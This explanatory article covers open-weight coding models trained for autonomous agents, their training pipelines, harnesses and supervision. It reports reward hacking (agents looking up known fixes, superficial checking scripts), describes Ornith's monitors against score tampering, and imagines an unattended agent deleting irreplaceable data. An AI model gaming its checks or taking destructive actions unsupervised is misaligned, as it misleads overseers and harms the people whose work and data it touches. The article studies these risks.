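# Open-weight coding models built for autonomous agents, and the safety questions they raise

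## Open weights, coding models and agents

An open-weight coding model is a language model that writes and edits software and whose trained parameters anyone can download. Developers now train many such models to work as agents that read files, run commands and act on the results over many steps, often without a person reviewing each one. Prominent examples include Alibaba's Qwen, Z.ai's GLM and Moonshot AI's Kimi, all from China. Companies run these models on their own machines to cut costs or to keep their source code in-house. Running them this way also raises safety questions, because whoever downloads the weights decides what the agent may do and who, if anyone, monitors it.

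### Weights, and what it means to publish them

A language model is a very long calculation that turns a text into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). The weights are the numbers in that calculation. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes them as billions of parameters, adjusted during training, that represent the model's knowledge. They are stored as files. The files for Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI published on 27 July 2026, take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026). Anyone with the files and enough hardware can run the model without further contact with its maker, retrain it, or pass on an altered copy.

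The weights of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stay on servers that the developer or a licensed host controls. Customers send text to the model and get text back. A company may keep some models closed and publish the weights of others. Alibaba kept its flagship Qwen4-Max closed in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. In December it published the weights of a much smaller Qwen4 model, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

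An open-weight model is still open-weight when a company sells hosted access to it, but the hosted version may differ from the downloadable one. Alibaba sells access to Qwen3.8-Max, which it builds on the downloadable Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. The hosted version accepts images and has built-in tools, while the downloadable version, according to the model card from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, handles only text. Testing the hosted version is therefore not exactly the same as testing the model people download.

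"Open source" is a stronger claim than "open-weight". In software, it means that anyone may read, use, change and share the source code for any purpose. Weights are the product of training, and nobody could rebuild a model from them without the training code and data. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max but has not disclosed its training data or methods, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. A model's licence can also be too restrictive to qualify as open source. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026) opens with the same grant of permission as the permissive MIT licence, but a company with more than $20 million in yearly revenue needs a separate agreement before it can resell the model as a cloud service, as the newsletter Interconnected pointed out. That restriction makes K3 open-weight but not open source, although CBS News describes Kimi as both.

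### How a coding agent works

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a program that misreads dates. The harness, which is the software around the model, sends the model this request and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, a short structured message that specifies an action, in this case running the project's tests. The model can only produce text, so the harness runs the command and adds the output, which reports an error in one line of a file, to the model's next input. The model then makes further tool calls to read the file, change the line and rerun the tests, which now pass. The loop ends when the model writes a closing message that contains no tool call. It would also have ended if the run had reached a limit on steps, time or tokens.

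A coding agent's run can be long. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), from Beihang University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and IQuest Research, describes runs in which an agent built complete software projects from written descriptions. The median run kept for training took 64 model turns. Qwen set an eight-hour limit per run in one of its in-house coding tests. The record of a run, called its trajectory, has to fit into the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. In the evaluations in *From Repositories to Training Environments*, the window held 262,144 tokens, and the harness automatically condensed the record whenever it filled 80 percent of that space. Late in a long run, the model may therefore be working from a shortened account of what happened early on.

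A model and its harness can come from different companies. Both Qwen and the university researchers ran open Qwen models inside Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. OpenHands' *Open Models Are Closing the Coding Gap* says that some pairings work less well because vendors tune prompts, tool definitions and models together, and that engineers at the consultancy Thoughtworks who connected Kimi to Claude Code concluded that it was not the best tool for that model, even though it was cheaper to run. OpenHands develops a harness meant for any model, so it has an interest in making this argument. The separation matters for safety because permissions, limits and logs are largely settings of the harness, and whoever runs a downloaded model chooses the harness or writes one.

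The agent loop is the latest of several ways to use language models for programming. GitHub Copilot, introduced in 2021, suggested the next few lines inside an editor, and the programmer accepted or rejected them. Chat assistants, which spread from late 2022, answered questions with whole blocks of code, but a person usually still copied the code, ran it and reported what went wrong. Agents run the code and check the results themselves. Developers first trained agents mostly on bug fixes and small features in existing projects, and by 2026 were also giving them entire projects to write from a specification.

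### Training against automatic checks

A model first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it code, which makes it good at producing code that looks right. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks, a scoring rule assigns each attempt a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the choices that led to high rewards more likely. Programming suits this method unusually well because a computer can check code by running it, without a human judge. Poolside, a San Francisco company, used reinforcement learning from code execution to build its Laguna S 2.1 model, according to The Next Web's *Poolside releases Laguna S 2.1*.

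Such training needs a large supply of executable environments, which are packaged projects in which code can run. *From Repositories to Training Environments* defines an environment as a written specification, an isolated workspace, a verifier and a reference solution. The agent receives the specification and workspace and produces a project, which the verifier scores from 0 to 1. Before using an environment, the researchers require that the reference solution scores 1 and the untouched workspace scores 0. These conditions catch broken tests and tests that pass even when no work has been done, but they cannot guarantee that every project scoring 1 does what the specification intended.

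A verifier is also useful outside reinforcement learning. The same researchers had the large Qwen3.8-Max attempt each of 10,159 environments five times, discarded the low-scoring runs, and trained the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to imitate the 10,947 that remained. The small model's score on NL2Repo-Bench, which asks for complete projects, rose from 23.8 to 46.4. That benchmark closely resembles the training tasks, so the gains of 1.3 to 6.8 points on four others are probably a better guide to how well the skill transfers.

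### Total and active parameters

Most of the large models here are mixture-of-experts models. In an ordinary ("dense") model, every token passes through all the weights. A mixture-of-experts model splits part of each layer into many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The name is slightly misleading, because nobody assigns an expert a subject such as Python or databases. The model's size is given as both total parameters, the number in its files, and active parameters, the number used for each token.

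The name Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B gives the model's total and active parameter counts, 2.4 trillion and 95 billion. Each expert layer has 512 experts, and each token goes through ten that the router selects plus one that all tokens share. The experts hold roughly 2.37 trillion parameters, of which a token uses about 51 billion, based on the dimensions on Qwen's model card and assuming the usual three weight matrices per expert. All tokens use the same remaining 44 billion active parameters, which are mostly in the attention layers.

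The computation a model needs per token depends mainly on its number of active parameters. As a rule of thumb, each active parameter requires two arithmetic operations. Two models that Qwen released in April 2026 show the effect. Qwen3.6-27B is dense and needs about 54 billion operations per token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is larger on disk but has only 3 billion active parameters, so it needs about 6 billion operations, a ninth as many. The hardware also fetches fewer weights from memory for each token it generates. The savings add up quickly for agents, which can use hundreds of thousands of input tokens in a single run to fix one reported issue, by OpenHands' estimate. Qwen3-Coder-Next, which Alibaba trained specifically for coding agents, also has 3 billion active parameters.

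All of a model's experts have to be in memory, because the next token may need different ones, so the total parameter count determines what hardware can hold the model. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerator chips for Kimi K3. Laguna S 2.1, with 118 billion parameters in total and 8 billion active, fits on one Nvidia DGX Spark desktop machine because its weights take up about 59 gigabytes at four bits per parameter. Storing weights in fewer bits (quantization) usually reduces accuracy somewhat, but it lets private individuals run capable models.

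### The main model families at the end of 2026

Seven open-weight families matter most for agentic coding: Qwen, GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek, Poolside's Laguna, Devstral from the French company Mistral AI, and MiMo from the Chinese electronics maker Xiaomi. Their terms of use vary, sometimes within one family. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence and advertised "no regional limits" in documentation quoted by SemiAnalysis. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B, which it says can run on consumer hardware, under the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence but put licensing limits on the far larger Max-class model, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*.

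TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service in October and published the weights in early November on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the licence has two conditions. Companies that offer the model to others as a service and take in more than $20 million a year must sign an agreement with Moonshot. Products with over 100 million monthly users, or over $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name.

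| Model | Developer | Weights published | Total / active parameters | Licence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | June 2026 | 744 billion / 40 billion | MIT | SemiAnalysis; *From Repositories to Training Environments* |
| Laguna S 2.1 | Poolside | July 2026 | 118 billion / 8 billion | OpenMDW | The Next Web |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Alibaba | August 2026 | 2.4 trillion / 95 billion | Custom | Qwen; *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* |
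| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | November 2026 | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion | Custom | Metro Libre |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | Alibaba | December 2026 | 35 billion / 3 billion | Apache 2.0 | TechNode |

DeepSeek's V4-Pro is among the largest, with 1.6 trillion total parameters, 49 billion of them active. Developers may not keep releasing the weights of the most capable models in these families. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It did release the 320-billion-parameter GLM-5.3 Flash under the MIT license. In December, TechNode reported that DeepSeek had set safety conditions for publishing the weights of its most capable models.

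### How far open models trail closed ones

The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, Epoch estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 (150) and GPT-5.5 (158). For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 in November 2025. Single comparisons like this are rough, since Epoch's uncertainty range for K2.6 runs from 148 to 159 and overlaps with the range for GPT-5.5.

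Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted that the gap had widened slightly since Epoch's previous estimate of about three months, from October 2025. In late November 2026, the May figure was still the newest general estimate listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. It predates Kimi K3, Qwen3.8, Kimi K3.1 Pro and several stronger closed models, so the gap at the end of the year could be smaller or larger.

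A single average "distance" between open and closed models also obscures which abilities the open models have caught up on, as Lambert argued in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026). Epoch estimates a gap of six to seven months on cyber tasks, longer than its general estimate. The gap also varies widely within coding. *From Repositories to Training Environments* reports that Qwen3.8-Max trails Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5 by less than 3 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks (86.6 against 89.1), but by 19 points on NL2Repo-Bench (55.9 against 75.3).

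## What makes a coding model one for agents

Developers advertise very different coding models as "agentic", so the word is weak evidence of what a model can do on its own. The model's training is better evidence. An agent-trained coding model is one that its developer trained largely on completing tasks through tools in executable environments. Its training may also include other work, such as conversation or code completion, so the category is a matter of degree.

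One way to judge how far a coding model is built for agents is to ask how much of its training signal would remain if no person ever read its output. The training signal is what the training algorithm uses to favor one output over another. When an agent repairs a program that misreads dates, the tests pass or fail whether or not anybody looks at the code, so that signal would remain. A score for a clear and friendly explanation would lose its point, because only a reader needs the explanation.

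Developers often have a second language model rate explanations in place of a person, but the rating still reflects how well the explanation serves a reader. Pretraining doesn't distinguish the models, since every language model begins by predicting existing text and nobody needs to read those predictions. The models differ in the training stages after pretraining.

A model can be trained entirely with automatic checks without being an agent model. For example, a developer might train a model only on programming-competition problems, where it writes each program in one go and a computer runs the tests. That model has never called a tool, received an error message or recovered from its own mistake. The definition therefore requires tools and environments as well as automatic checks.

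### Where the tasks come from

Qwen describes Qwen3-Coder-Next as designed for coding agents and local development. Its training, described in *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), depends on a huge supply of tasks that a computer can check. The team produced slightly more than 800,000 of these from real bug fixes and about the same number from artificial bugs.

The real fixes come from GitHub, a site where programmers share and maintain code. A programmer who has fixed a bug submits the change as a pull request, which the project's maintainers review before accepting. Many pull requests also add a test for the bug. The team split each one into the buggy code, the fix and the test, and discarded any that overlapped with the benchmarks it planned to use later. A software agent then packaged the project in a container, an environment where the code can run, and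 wrote a script to check solutions. This produced 807,693 tasks from 52,960 projects. Python accounts for a quarter of them, followed by JavaScript and TypeScript, Go, Java and Rust.

The team made another 851,898 tasks by breaking working code. It took projects from public collections that already came with containers and tests, and inserted bugs, some written by a language model and others produced by mechanical rules. Because one project can hold any number of artificial bugs, the team needed only 5,019 projects, which averaged 170 tasks each, compared with 15 per project for the pull requests. A language model wrote a matching bug report for each task, and the team removed the test files that exposed the bug so that the agent could not work backwards from them. About 98 percent of these tasks are in Python, so most of the variety in programming languages comes from the pull requests.

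Every task's checking script has to fail on the code with the bug and pass on the code without it. *From Repositories to Training Environments* uses the same precaution against empty and broken tests. In the date example, the pull request contains both versions of the code and a test that enters 03/04/2026 and expects 3 April. For an artificial bug, the project's existing tests have to fail once the bug is in place and pass again when the team removes it.

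A script could pass this check by searching the file for the corrected line instead of running the program. It would fail on the old version and pass on the new one, but it would also reject any correct fix with different wording. Cao and colleagues report that the agents building the environments took superficial shortcuts in their checking scripts. In response, the team began automatically detecting scripts that did not really work and trained a dedicated model to build better environments. Another agent then looked for ambiguous tasks and for tests that did not match the task description.

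### From base model to coding agent

Qwen3-Coder-Next started as Qwen3-Next, a general model with the same 80 billion parameters. The team continued pretraining it on trillions of tokens chosen for programming, a stage developers call mid-training. Most of the material was ordinary code and web text, because the team had found that too much synthetic data made a model narrow and harder to adapt later.

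The team's aims had changed since Qwen2.5-Coder, its coding model from 2024. The number of programming languages in the training data rose from 92 to 370, and the context window in training grew from 32,768 tokens to 262,144. A long agent run can fill the larger window, which a person who wants one function written rarely needs. The team also put much more weight on whole projects, arranging about 600 billion tokens of code so that the new model could learn how files depend on each other. It found this more useful than training on single files alone.

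Mid-training also included recorded agent runs. A larger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B, attempted the synthetic tasks in six harnesses, including OpenHands, Claude Code and Alibaba's own Qwen Code. The team removed runs that failed, lacked a proper ending or contained malformed tool calls. Qwen3-Coder-Next then learned to imitate the remaining runs by predicting them token by token. At this stage, it had not yet received rewards for its own attempts.

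The way developers cut up training text matters more for agents. Developers usually join documents into one long stream and cut it into pieces of equal length. A harness typically describes its tools only once, at the start of a run, so a cut in the middle separates later tool calls from that description. In the team's comparison, the usual method cut 30.2 percent of documents. The team instead packed whole documents together and split only those too long for the context window. In a simplified bug-fixing test, the share of answers with no code change fell from 38.9 to 25.0 percent.

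The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on selected good answers. Some of these were agent runs that the team verified by execution. For others, an agent acting as a user tried to run the proposed code or commands, and the team dropped answers that did not advance the user's task. The team also had its strongest in-house models write several answers to each request, and a judge model compared them in pairs using a checklist that included factual accuracy, usefulness and conversational style.

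The team then made four specialist versions of the fine-tuned model, which it calls experts. Each is a complete model, unlike the experts inside a mixture-of-experts layer. One specialized in web development, and the team filtered its training data by opening each generated page in a browser. A vision-language model judged the screenshots for layout and completeness, and compared the page before and after automated clicks to check whether the buttons worked. Much of the training for the "user experience" expert concerned the exact format of tool calls in different harnesses.

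The other two versions learned by reinforcement learning. One wrote code in a single answer and received rewards for passing unit tests, which are short programs that each check one piece of behaviour. The team had models generate these tests and kept those on which independently written solutions agreed most. The software engineering version worked in a live environment over many tool calls and received a reward for completing the whole task. The team reduced the reward for runs that exceeded the turn limit and penalised the exact tokens that made a tool call malformed. It also left out tasks that the model solved too easily. The average run grew from 50 turns to 130 during this training. The agents also found ways to look up known fixes online, a form of reward hacking that the team had to block.

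Finally, the team combined the four specialist versions into one through distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of others. The published model therefore needs no component to choose which specialist handles a request.

The table applies the thought experiment to each stage.

| Stage | Source of the training signal | What remains if nobody reads the output |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | Prediction of existing text, code and successful agent runs | All of it, though most is ordinary pretraining |
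| Supervised fine-tuning | Execution checks; a judge model's rankings | The execution checks, but not the rankings for style |
| Web development version | Screenshots and automated clicks | The click tests, but little of the visual judgement |
| User experience version | Rules for correct tool calls; in-house tests | Nearly all of it |
| Single-answer version | Unit tests | All of it, but without tools |
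| Software engineering version | Completed tasks after many tool calls | All of it |

Qwen3-Coder-Next clearly fits the definition, although Cao and colleagues do not report how much each specialist contributed to the final model.

### Tool formats and harnesses

A person can read an answer in almost any layout, but a harness accepts tool calls only in a specific format, which varies between harnesses. Some use JSON, a common notation for structured data. JSON is awkward for code because the model has to mark every line break and quotation mark inside a string with an extra character. The team therefore added its own format, based on XML-style tags, in which the model can write code without those extra characters.

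A tool chat template is the format in which a harness describes its tools, receives calls and returns results. Many developers train with one template. The Qwen team collected 21 from other models and from harnesses. To test whether the variety itself helped, it trained versions of the model with different numbers of templates but the same amount of data and the same training settings. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports with tests, rose with the number of templates.

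When the team trained and tested models in the same harness, more tokens of agent data in mid-training steadily improved the results. Models trained on runs from one harness gained much less in others. Training in OpenHands, which is highly specialized for software engineering, helped little in the simpler SWE-agent, while training in SWE-agent helped moderately in OpenHands. Apparently, part of what a model learns in mid-training is a set of habits specific to one harness.

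The finished model scored between 70.6 and 71.3 percent on SWE-bench Verified in three different harnesses. Its training data included runs from all three, so the result shows that a developer can train one model to work about equally well in several harnesses, but not how well the model would do in a harness it wasn't trained on.

The team also built a test of tool-call format alone. They gave ten models the instructions and tool descriptions from five harnesses and counted how often each model produced a call in the required form.

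| Model | Average (%) | Lowest of five | Highest of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7 | 87.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 92.7 | 83.0 | 98.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.0 | 57.0 | 98.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.4 | 61.0 | 100.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 79.3 | 70.0 | 91.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 77.3 | 48.0 | 93.8 |
| GLM-4.6 | 75.7 | 24.0 | 100.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 71.3 | 57.4 | 100.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 69.9 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
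| GPT-5.2 | 49.3 | 14.0 | 84.0 |

GLM-4.7 got every call right in one harness and none in another, so a low score here is weak evidence of how well a model programs. Part of Qwen3-Coder-Next's average score may also reflect practice with the same formats. Alibaba designed the test, and the harnesses it names in describing the test include Cline, whose format is among the 21 training templates. DeepSeek-V3.2, a general model, still scored slightly higher than Qwen3-Coder-Next.

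When someone runs a downloaded model, a format error usually wastes a turn or makes the run fail. A model that handles many formats is easier to put into any harness, including one its developer never considered and that doesn't limit what the agent may do.

### Mixed and general models

Qwen3-Coder-Next keeps some abilities that make sense only with a person at the keyboard, such as filling in missing code in the middle of a file, as an editor's autocomplete does. The team trained this ability in two formats and found that the model did better when it wrote suggestions as search-and-replace edits. The team thinks this is probably because such edits resemble the pull requests in the training data. A small program converts the edits into the form that autocomplete tools expect. Code completion and the training on conversational style make Qwen3-Coder-Next a mixed case, though most of what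 the team added after pretraining concerns tasks and tools.

GLM-5.3 raises a different difficulty because it is a general model that its developer sells for coding. TechNode (2026) reported that it has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that Z.ai attributes the improvement to post-training, the stages after pretraining. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 50 percent higher than GLM-5.2 on Z.ai Code Bench, but this is the company's internal test. According to SiliconANGLE, a "judge agent" checked that each task was solvable before GLM-5.3 attempted it, and automated pipelines produced the reward signals. Z.ai also used asynchronous reinforcement learning, which speeds up training. This method generally lets the training algorithm continue without waiting for the slowest runs, which helps considerably when some take minutes and others take hours.

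In the thought experiment, much of what distinguishes GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2 would remain without a reader, so it is reasonable to call GLM-5.3 agent-trained even though it can also discuss history or write a letter. Z.ai offers it through a subscription called the GLM Coding Plan, but that name isn't evidence either way, since a company could sell any model under it. Sorting models by name would also be a mistake. A company that took precautions only with models that have "Coder" in their names would miss GLM-5.3, whose post-training improved both its coding and its ability to find and exploit software flaws.

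### Learning from another agent's runs

SERA, a family of coding agents from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle, is another check on the definition, because its training involved agents and tools but no tests of whether the code worked. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) had an existing model, the teacher, produce agent runs, then trained a smaller model, the student, to imitate them. For most experiments the teacher was GLM-4.5-Air, with 110 billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-32B.

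The method begins by sending the teacher to a randomly chosen function with a vague message that it has some type of bug, drawn from a list of 51. There may be no such bug. The teacher looks around and changes something, often by tidying the code or improving its documentation. It then writes a description of its change in the style of a pull request. In a fresh run, the teacher receives only this description and tries to make the same change again. The researchers compare the two changes line by line with the formula

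r = |P₂ ∩ P₁| / |P₁|

where P₁ is the set of lines in the original change and P₂ the set in the repeated one. If the original changed four lines and the repeated attempt contains three of them, r is 0.75. The researchers call a run with r between 0 and 1 "soft-verified". Nothing in this comparison shows that the code is correct. It only shows that the teacher roughly did what the description asked.

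Shen and colleagues trained student models on runs selected at different thresholds of r, with up to 7,400 runs each, and found no clear difference. Even runs in which the teacher reproduced none of the original lines were as useful as perfect matches. Their explanation is that a failed run can still show how to explore a project and turn an intention into an edit. The finding may not hold for much larger amounts of data or much stronger students. Shen and colleagues expect that frontier models may need reinforcement learning, because those models have no stronger teacher to imitate.

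SERA still counts as agent-trained. It learned from runs in which a teacher model used tools in real containers, and no part of the training depended on someone reading the output. SERA learned the same kind of work as Qwen3-Coder-Next, so a definition should not exclude it for lacking a passing test for every task.

Dropping the tests also makes the method cheap, because it can use any project, including a private one with few tests. Specializing a model in one project takes about 8,000 of these runs as training data and costs $1,300. The researchers tried this on three open-source Python projects from SWE-bench Verified and scored each specialized model on its own project's bug reports, with a context window of 32,000 tokens.

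| Project | Bug reports | Specialized SERA (%) | Teacher, GLM-4.5-Air (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 231 | 52.2 ± 1.6 | 51.2 ± 1.8 |
| Sympy | 75 | 51.1 ± 1.5 | 48.9 ± 3.1 |
| Sphinx | 44 | 37.1 ± 7.0 | 43.5 ± 0.6 |

The specialized models matched a teacher more than three times their size on Django and Sympy, but fell behind it on Sphinx. Their leads on the first two were too small to show that they surpassed the teacher, given how much results varied when training was repeated. Training on the right project did help. A model trained only on general runs had not reached the teacher's level on Django after 16,000 runs, twice as many as the specialized model needed. The short context window also favoured SERA, which was never trained on anything longer. With 64,000 tokens, it fell behind competitors such as Mistral's Devstral Small 2.

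The cost of training a general coding agent depends on how well it must perform. Shen and colleagues estimate $2,000 to beat earlier models whose data and code are fully public, and $9,000 to match Devstral Small 2. Ai2's *Open Coding Agents* gives about $400 to equal the previous best open-source model and up to $12,000 to rival the best industry models of the same size. These sums are small because other developers had already paid for the student's pretraining and all of the teacher's training. Still, a company or anyone else who has downloaded the weights would now have to spend only these amounts. The method also trains a student to imitate whatever its teacher does, regardless of purpose.

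### Training a model to write its own harness

In all the training described so far, people designed the harness and the model learned to work in it. Ornith-1.0, an open-weight family that the little-known company DeepReinforce released in June 2026, also learns to improve the scaffold, meaning the program logic that guides an attempt at a task. According to Open Source For You's *DeepReinforce Open Sources Ornith-1.0 Coding Models*, in each step of reinforcement learning the model proposes an improved scaffold for a task and then attempts the task with it. If the attempt succeeds, the reward strengthens both the choices that produced the scaffold and those that produced the solution.

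A model that writes its own scaffold could cheat by writing one that tampers with the scoring. To prevent this, DeepReinforce put the execution environment behind a boundary that the model cannot change. A monitor with fixed rules checks for attempts to alter the scoring or reach protected files. A language model whose weights stay fixed throughout training also acts as a judge, and can overrule a passing score when it detects cheating. The description "writes its own harness" is therefore too strong, because Ornith writes the strategy but people still decide where the code runs and what counts as success.

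ornith-ai's *Ornith-1.0-35B* reports clear gains over Qwen3.5-35B, a model of the same size from one of the two families on which DeepReinforce built Ornith. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Ornith scored 64.2 percent against 41.4 in one standard harness and 62.8 against 38.9 in Claude Code. These are ordinary harnesses written by other people, so the benefit of the training does not depend on Ornith having its own scaffold at the time of use. The model card does not compare Ornith with a model that received equally long training in a fixed harness. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain comes from learning to write scaffolds and how much from additional reinforcement learning of the usual kind.

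The thought experiment has an even clearer answer for Ornith than for Qwen3-Coder-Next, because people contribute less to the training and read less of the output. According to ornith-ai's *Ornith-1.5-397B*, Ornith's successor generates new training tasks as well as the scaffolds and solutions. People still design the rewards, but fewer of them need to look at any particular task. If the model drifted towards tasks that were easy to score but of little use, the training scores alone might not show it.

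A model of this kind can run outside a data centre. Willison (2026), in *Ornith-1.0*, ran a compressed 20-gigabyte version of the 35-billion-parameter model on his own equipment with a small harness called Pi. He asked it to find particular pieces of code in one of his projects, and found that it handled many tool calls competently. The trial was informal and covered only a few requests, most of which only required reading. Willison could find little information about DeepReinforce, yet the model's Hugging Face page later showed 2.8 million downloads in a month, more than twice the figure for Qwen3-Coder-Next. These counts include repeated and automated downloads, so the number of users is smaller.

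Laguna S 2.1 clearly qualifies by its training, since Poolside used reinforcement learning from code execution. Size is not part of the definition, but Laguna is more interesting because its compressed version can run on a desktop computer. Poolside's *Laguna S 2.1 NVFP4* lists Nvidia's desktop machine and an Apple Mac Studio with 128 gigabytes of memory as sufficient. In Poolside's own comparison, Laguna scored 70.2 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 64.0 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has six times as many active parameters, and 88.0 percent for Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5. Poolside's customers include government and defence organizations, and according to The Next Web, the company is betting that enterprises will pay to keep their prompts on their own hardware.

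### The same weights with and without approvals

Training makes a model suitable for unattended work, but whoever runs the model decides whether a person supervises it. Suppose a company follows Qwen's instructions to run Qwen3-Coder-Next on one of its own machines, as a local server that many harnesses can connect to. A programmer connects a harness from her editor and sets it to ask before every edit and command. The company also connects an automated pipeline that starts an agent each night for every new bug report. Both harnesses send requests to the same weights.

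After a failed build, the model might propose deleting a directory that it mistakes for temporary files. In the editor, the harness shows the command and waits. The programmer knows that the directory holds the only copy of some test data, so she refuses and types a short explanation, which becomes part of the model's next input. In the pipeline, the harness runs the command at once, and the model receives a message that the deletion succeeded and carries on. Somebody reviewing the proposed fix the next morning might not notice, because the code changes would not necessarily show that the data was gone.

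The model can make the same mistake in the editor or the pipeline, but in the editor a person can stop it before it has any effect. In the pipeline, the damage depends on settings somebody chose in advance, such as which files the container can reach, which passwords and access keys it holds, whether it has an internet connection and how long it may run. A company could make the pipeline safer than the editor by giving the agent only a disposable copy of the project, but a careless company could give it access to the live system.

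Approval in the editor is also a weaker safeguard on long runs. The software engineering version of Qwen3-Coder-Next averaged 130 turns per run by the end of its training. A programmer who approved every tool call in such a run would make well over a hundred decisions for one bug. She would probably soon start approving whole classes of commands in advance, so the agent would run more commands without individual review, as it does in the pipeline.

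The training gives the model little reason to take extra care when no person is present. The reward that Cao and colleagues describe for software engineering depends on completing the task, staying within the turn limit and formatting tool calls correctly. It doesn't reward pausing before a risky step or asking whether a directory matters. Other parts of the training covered safety behaviour, and a harness can instruct the model to be careful, but the two harnesses may give different instructions. They also describe the tools differently, which affects what the model does. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Qwen3-Coder-Next solved between 25.8 and 36.2 percent of the tasks, depending on the harness. The company therefore can't assume that an agent that behaved well in the editor will behave the same way at night, even though the weights are the same.

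## When instructions or tests fall short

A programmer who works alongside a coding agent can clarify a vague request by answering a question or rejecting the first attempt. She may also notice, as she reads the code or tries the program, that a change passes the tests but does the wrong thing. An agent that runs unattended overnight has to interpret unclear instructions by itself, and a passing test is often the only sign that it has finished.

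### Asking or guessing

Suppose a user reports only that an export gets dates wrong. The agent finds 03/04/2026 in the exported file, which could mean 3 April or 4 March. It can look for other dates in the project, ask the user, or pick one reading. Asking takes up the user's time and can stall an overnight run until morning. A wrong guess does little harm if the user can easily reverse it, but it can waste hours of work if the agent builds on it.

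A 2024 review rated 76 percent of the bug reports in SWE-bench as at least somewhat underspecified, and 39 percent as too vague to show what a successful solution would look like (cited in King and Flanigan, 2026, *Dialogue-SWEBench*). SWE-bench Verified is a subset made up of the clearer reports, so scores on it are weak evidence of how an agent handles a vague request.

King and Flanigan therefore turned its 500 problems into conversations by replacing each bug report with a short opening request that left out key details. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, played the user. It had the full report and a persona, but not the solution or the tests, and could not run code. The agent could message it through an extra tool and had up to 100 steps to produce a fix, which King and Flanigan then checked with the original tests.

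The researchers ran four models, two of them open-weight, in three agent designs. The first was unmodified OpenHands, and the second was a version of OpenHands built to resolve ambiguity by asking questions. The researchers created the third, in which the model keeps a list of the details it needs, such as the expected behaviour, marks the missing ones as unknown and fills them in through conversation.

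| Model | Weights | OpenHands (%) | Version built to ask (%) | Version with a list of details (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Closed | 34.3 | 54.2 | 58.8 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 47.5 | 54.6 | 58.0 |
| Devstral 2 Small (24B) | Open | 26.8 | 42.2 | 38.6 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B-A3B | Open | 23.2 | 25.4 | 32.3 |

Much of the gap between the closed and open models probably reflects programming ability. To measure how much talking to the user helped, King and Flanigan reran 50 of the problems with a user who was unavailable after the opening request. Qwen3 Coder's success rate fell from 38 to 26 percent and Devstral's from 42 to 32, while GPT-5's fell from 58 to 44 and GPT-5-mini's from 68 to 40. The open models gained less from talking to the user, though with only 50 problems, each problem counts for two percentage points.

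The harness strongly affected how many questions a model asked. Devstral's solve rate rose 15 points when the harness encouraged questions, but in 23 to 34 percent of its dialogues it never replied to the user and kept working until it ran out of steps. Asking more questions did not always help. In one dialogue, GPT-5 sent a long list of questions and the user answered two. GPT-5 never returned to an unanswered question about invalid input, and it wrote code that ignored such input although the user wanted an error. These models date from 2025 and the open ones are small, so the scores are a poor guide to the strongest open models of late 2026.

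*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested newer models on 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent first questions a simulated client who knows the full requirements, then writes the software without further help. A task counts as done only if the software passes every acceptance test. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 5 percent of the tasks when it had only the vague request, 39 percent after questioning the client, and 71 percent when it had the full requirements from the start. Questioning the client therefore closed about half the gap between having the vague request and having the full requirements.

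In the main comparison, Qwen3.8-Max completed 55 percent of the tasks, GLM-5.3 54 percent and Kimi K3 49 percent, against 67 percent for OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra. Each figure is uncertain by about ten points either way. The instructions told the agents to clarify missing details, so these results show how well agents can do by asking questions but don't show whether they would ask on their own.

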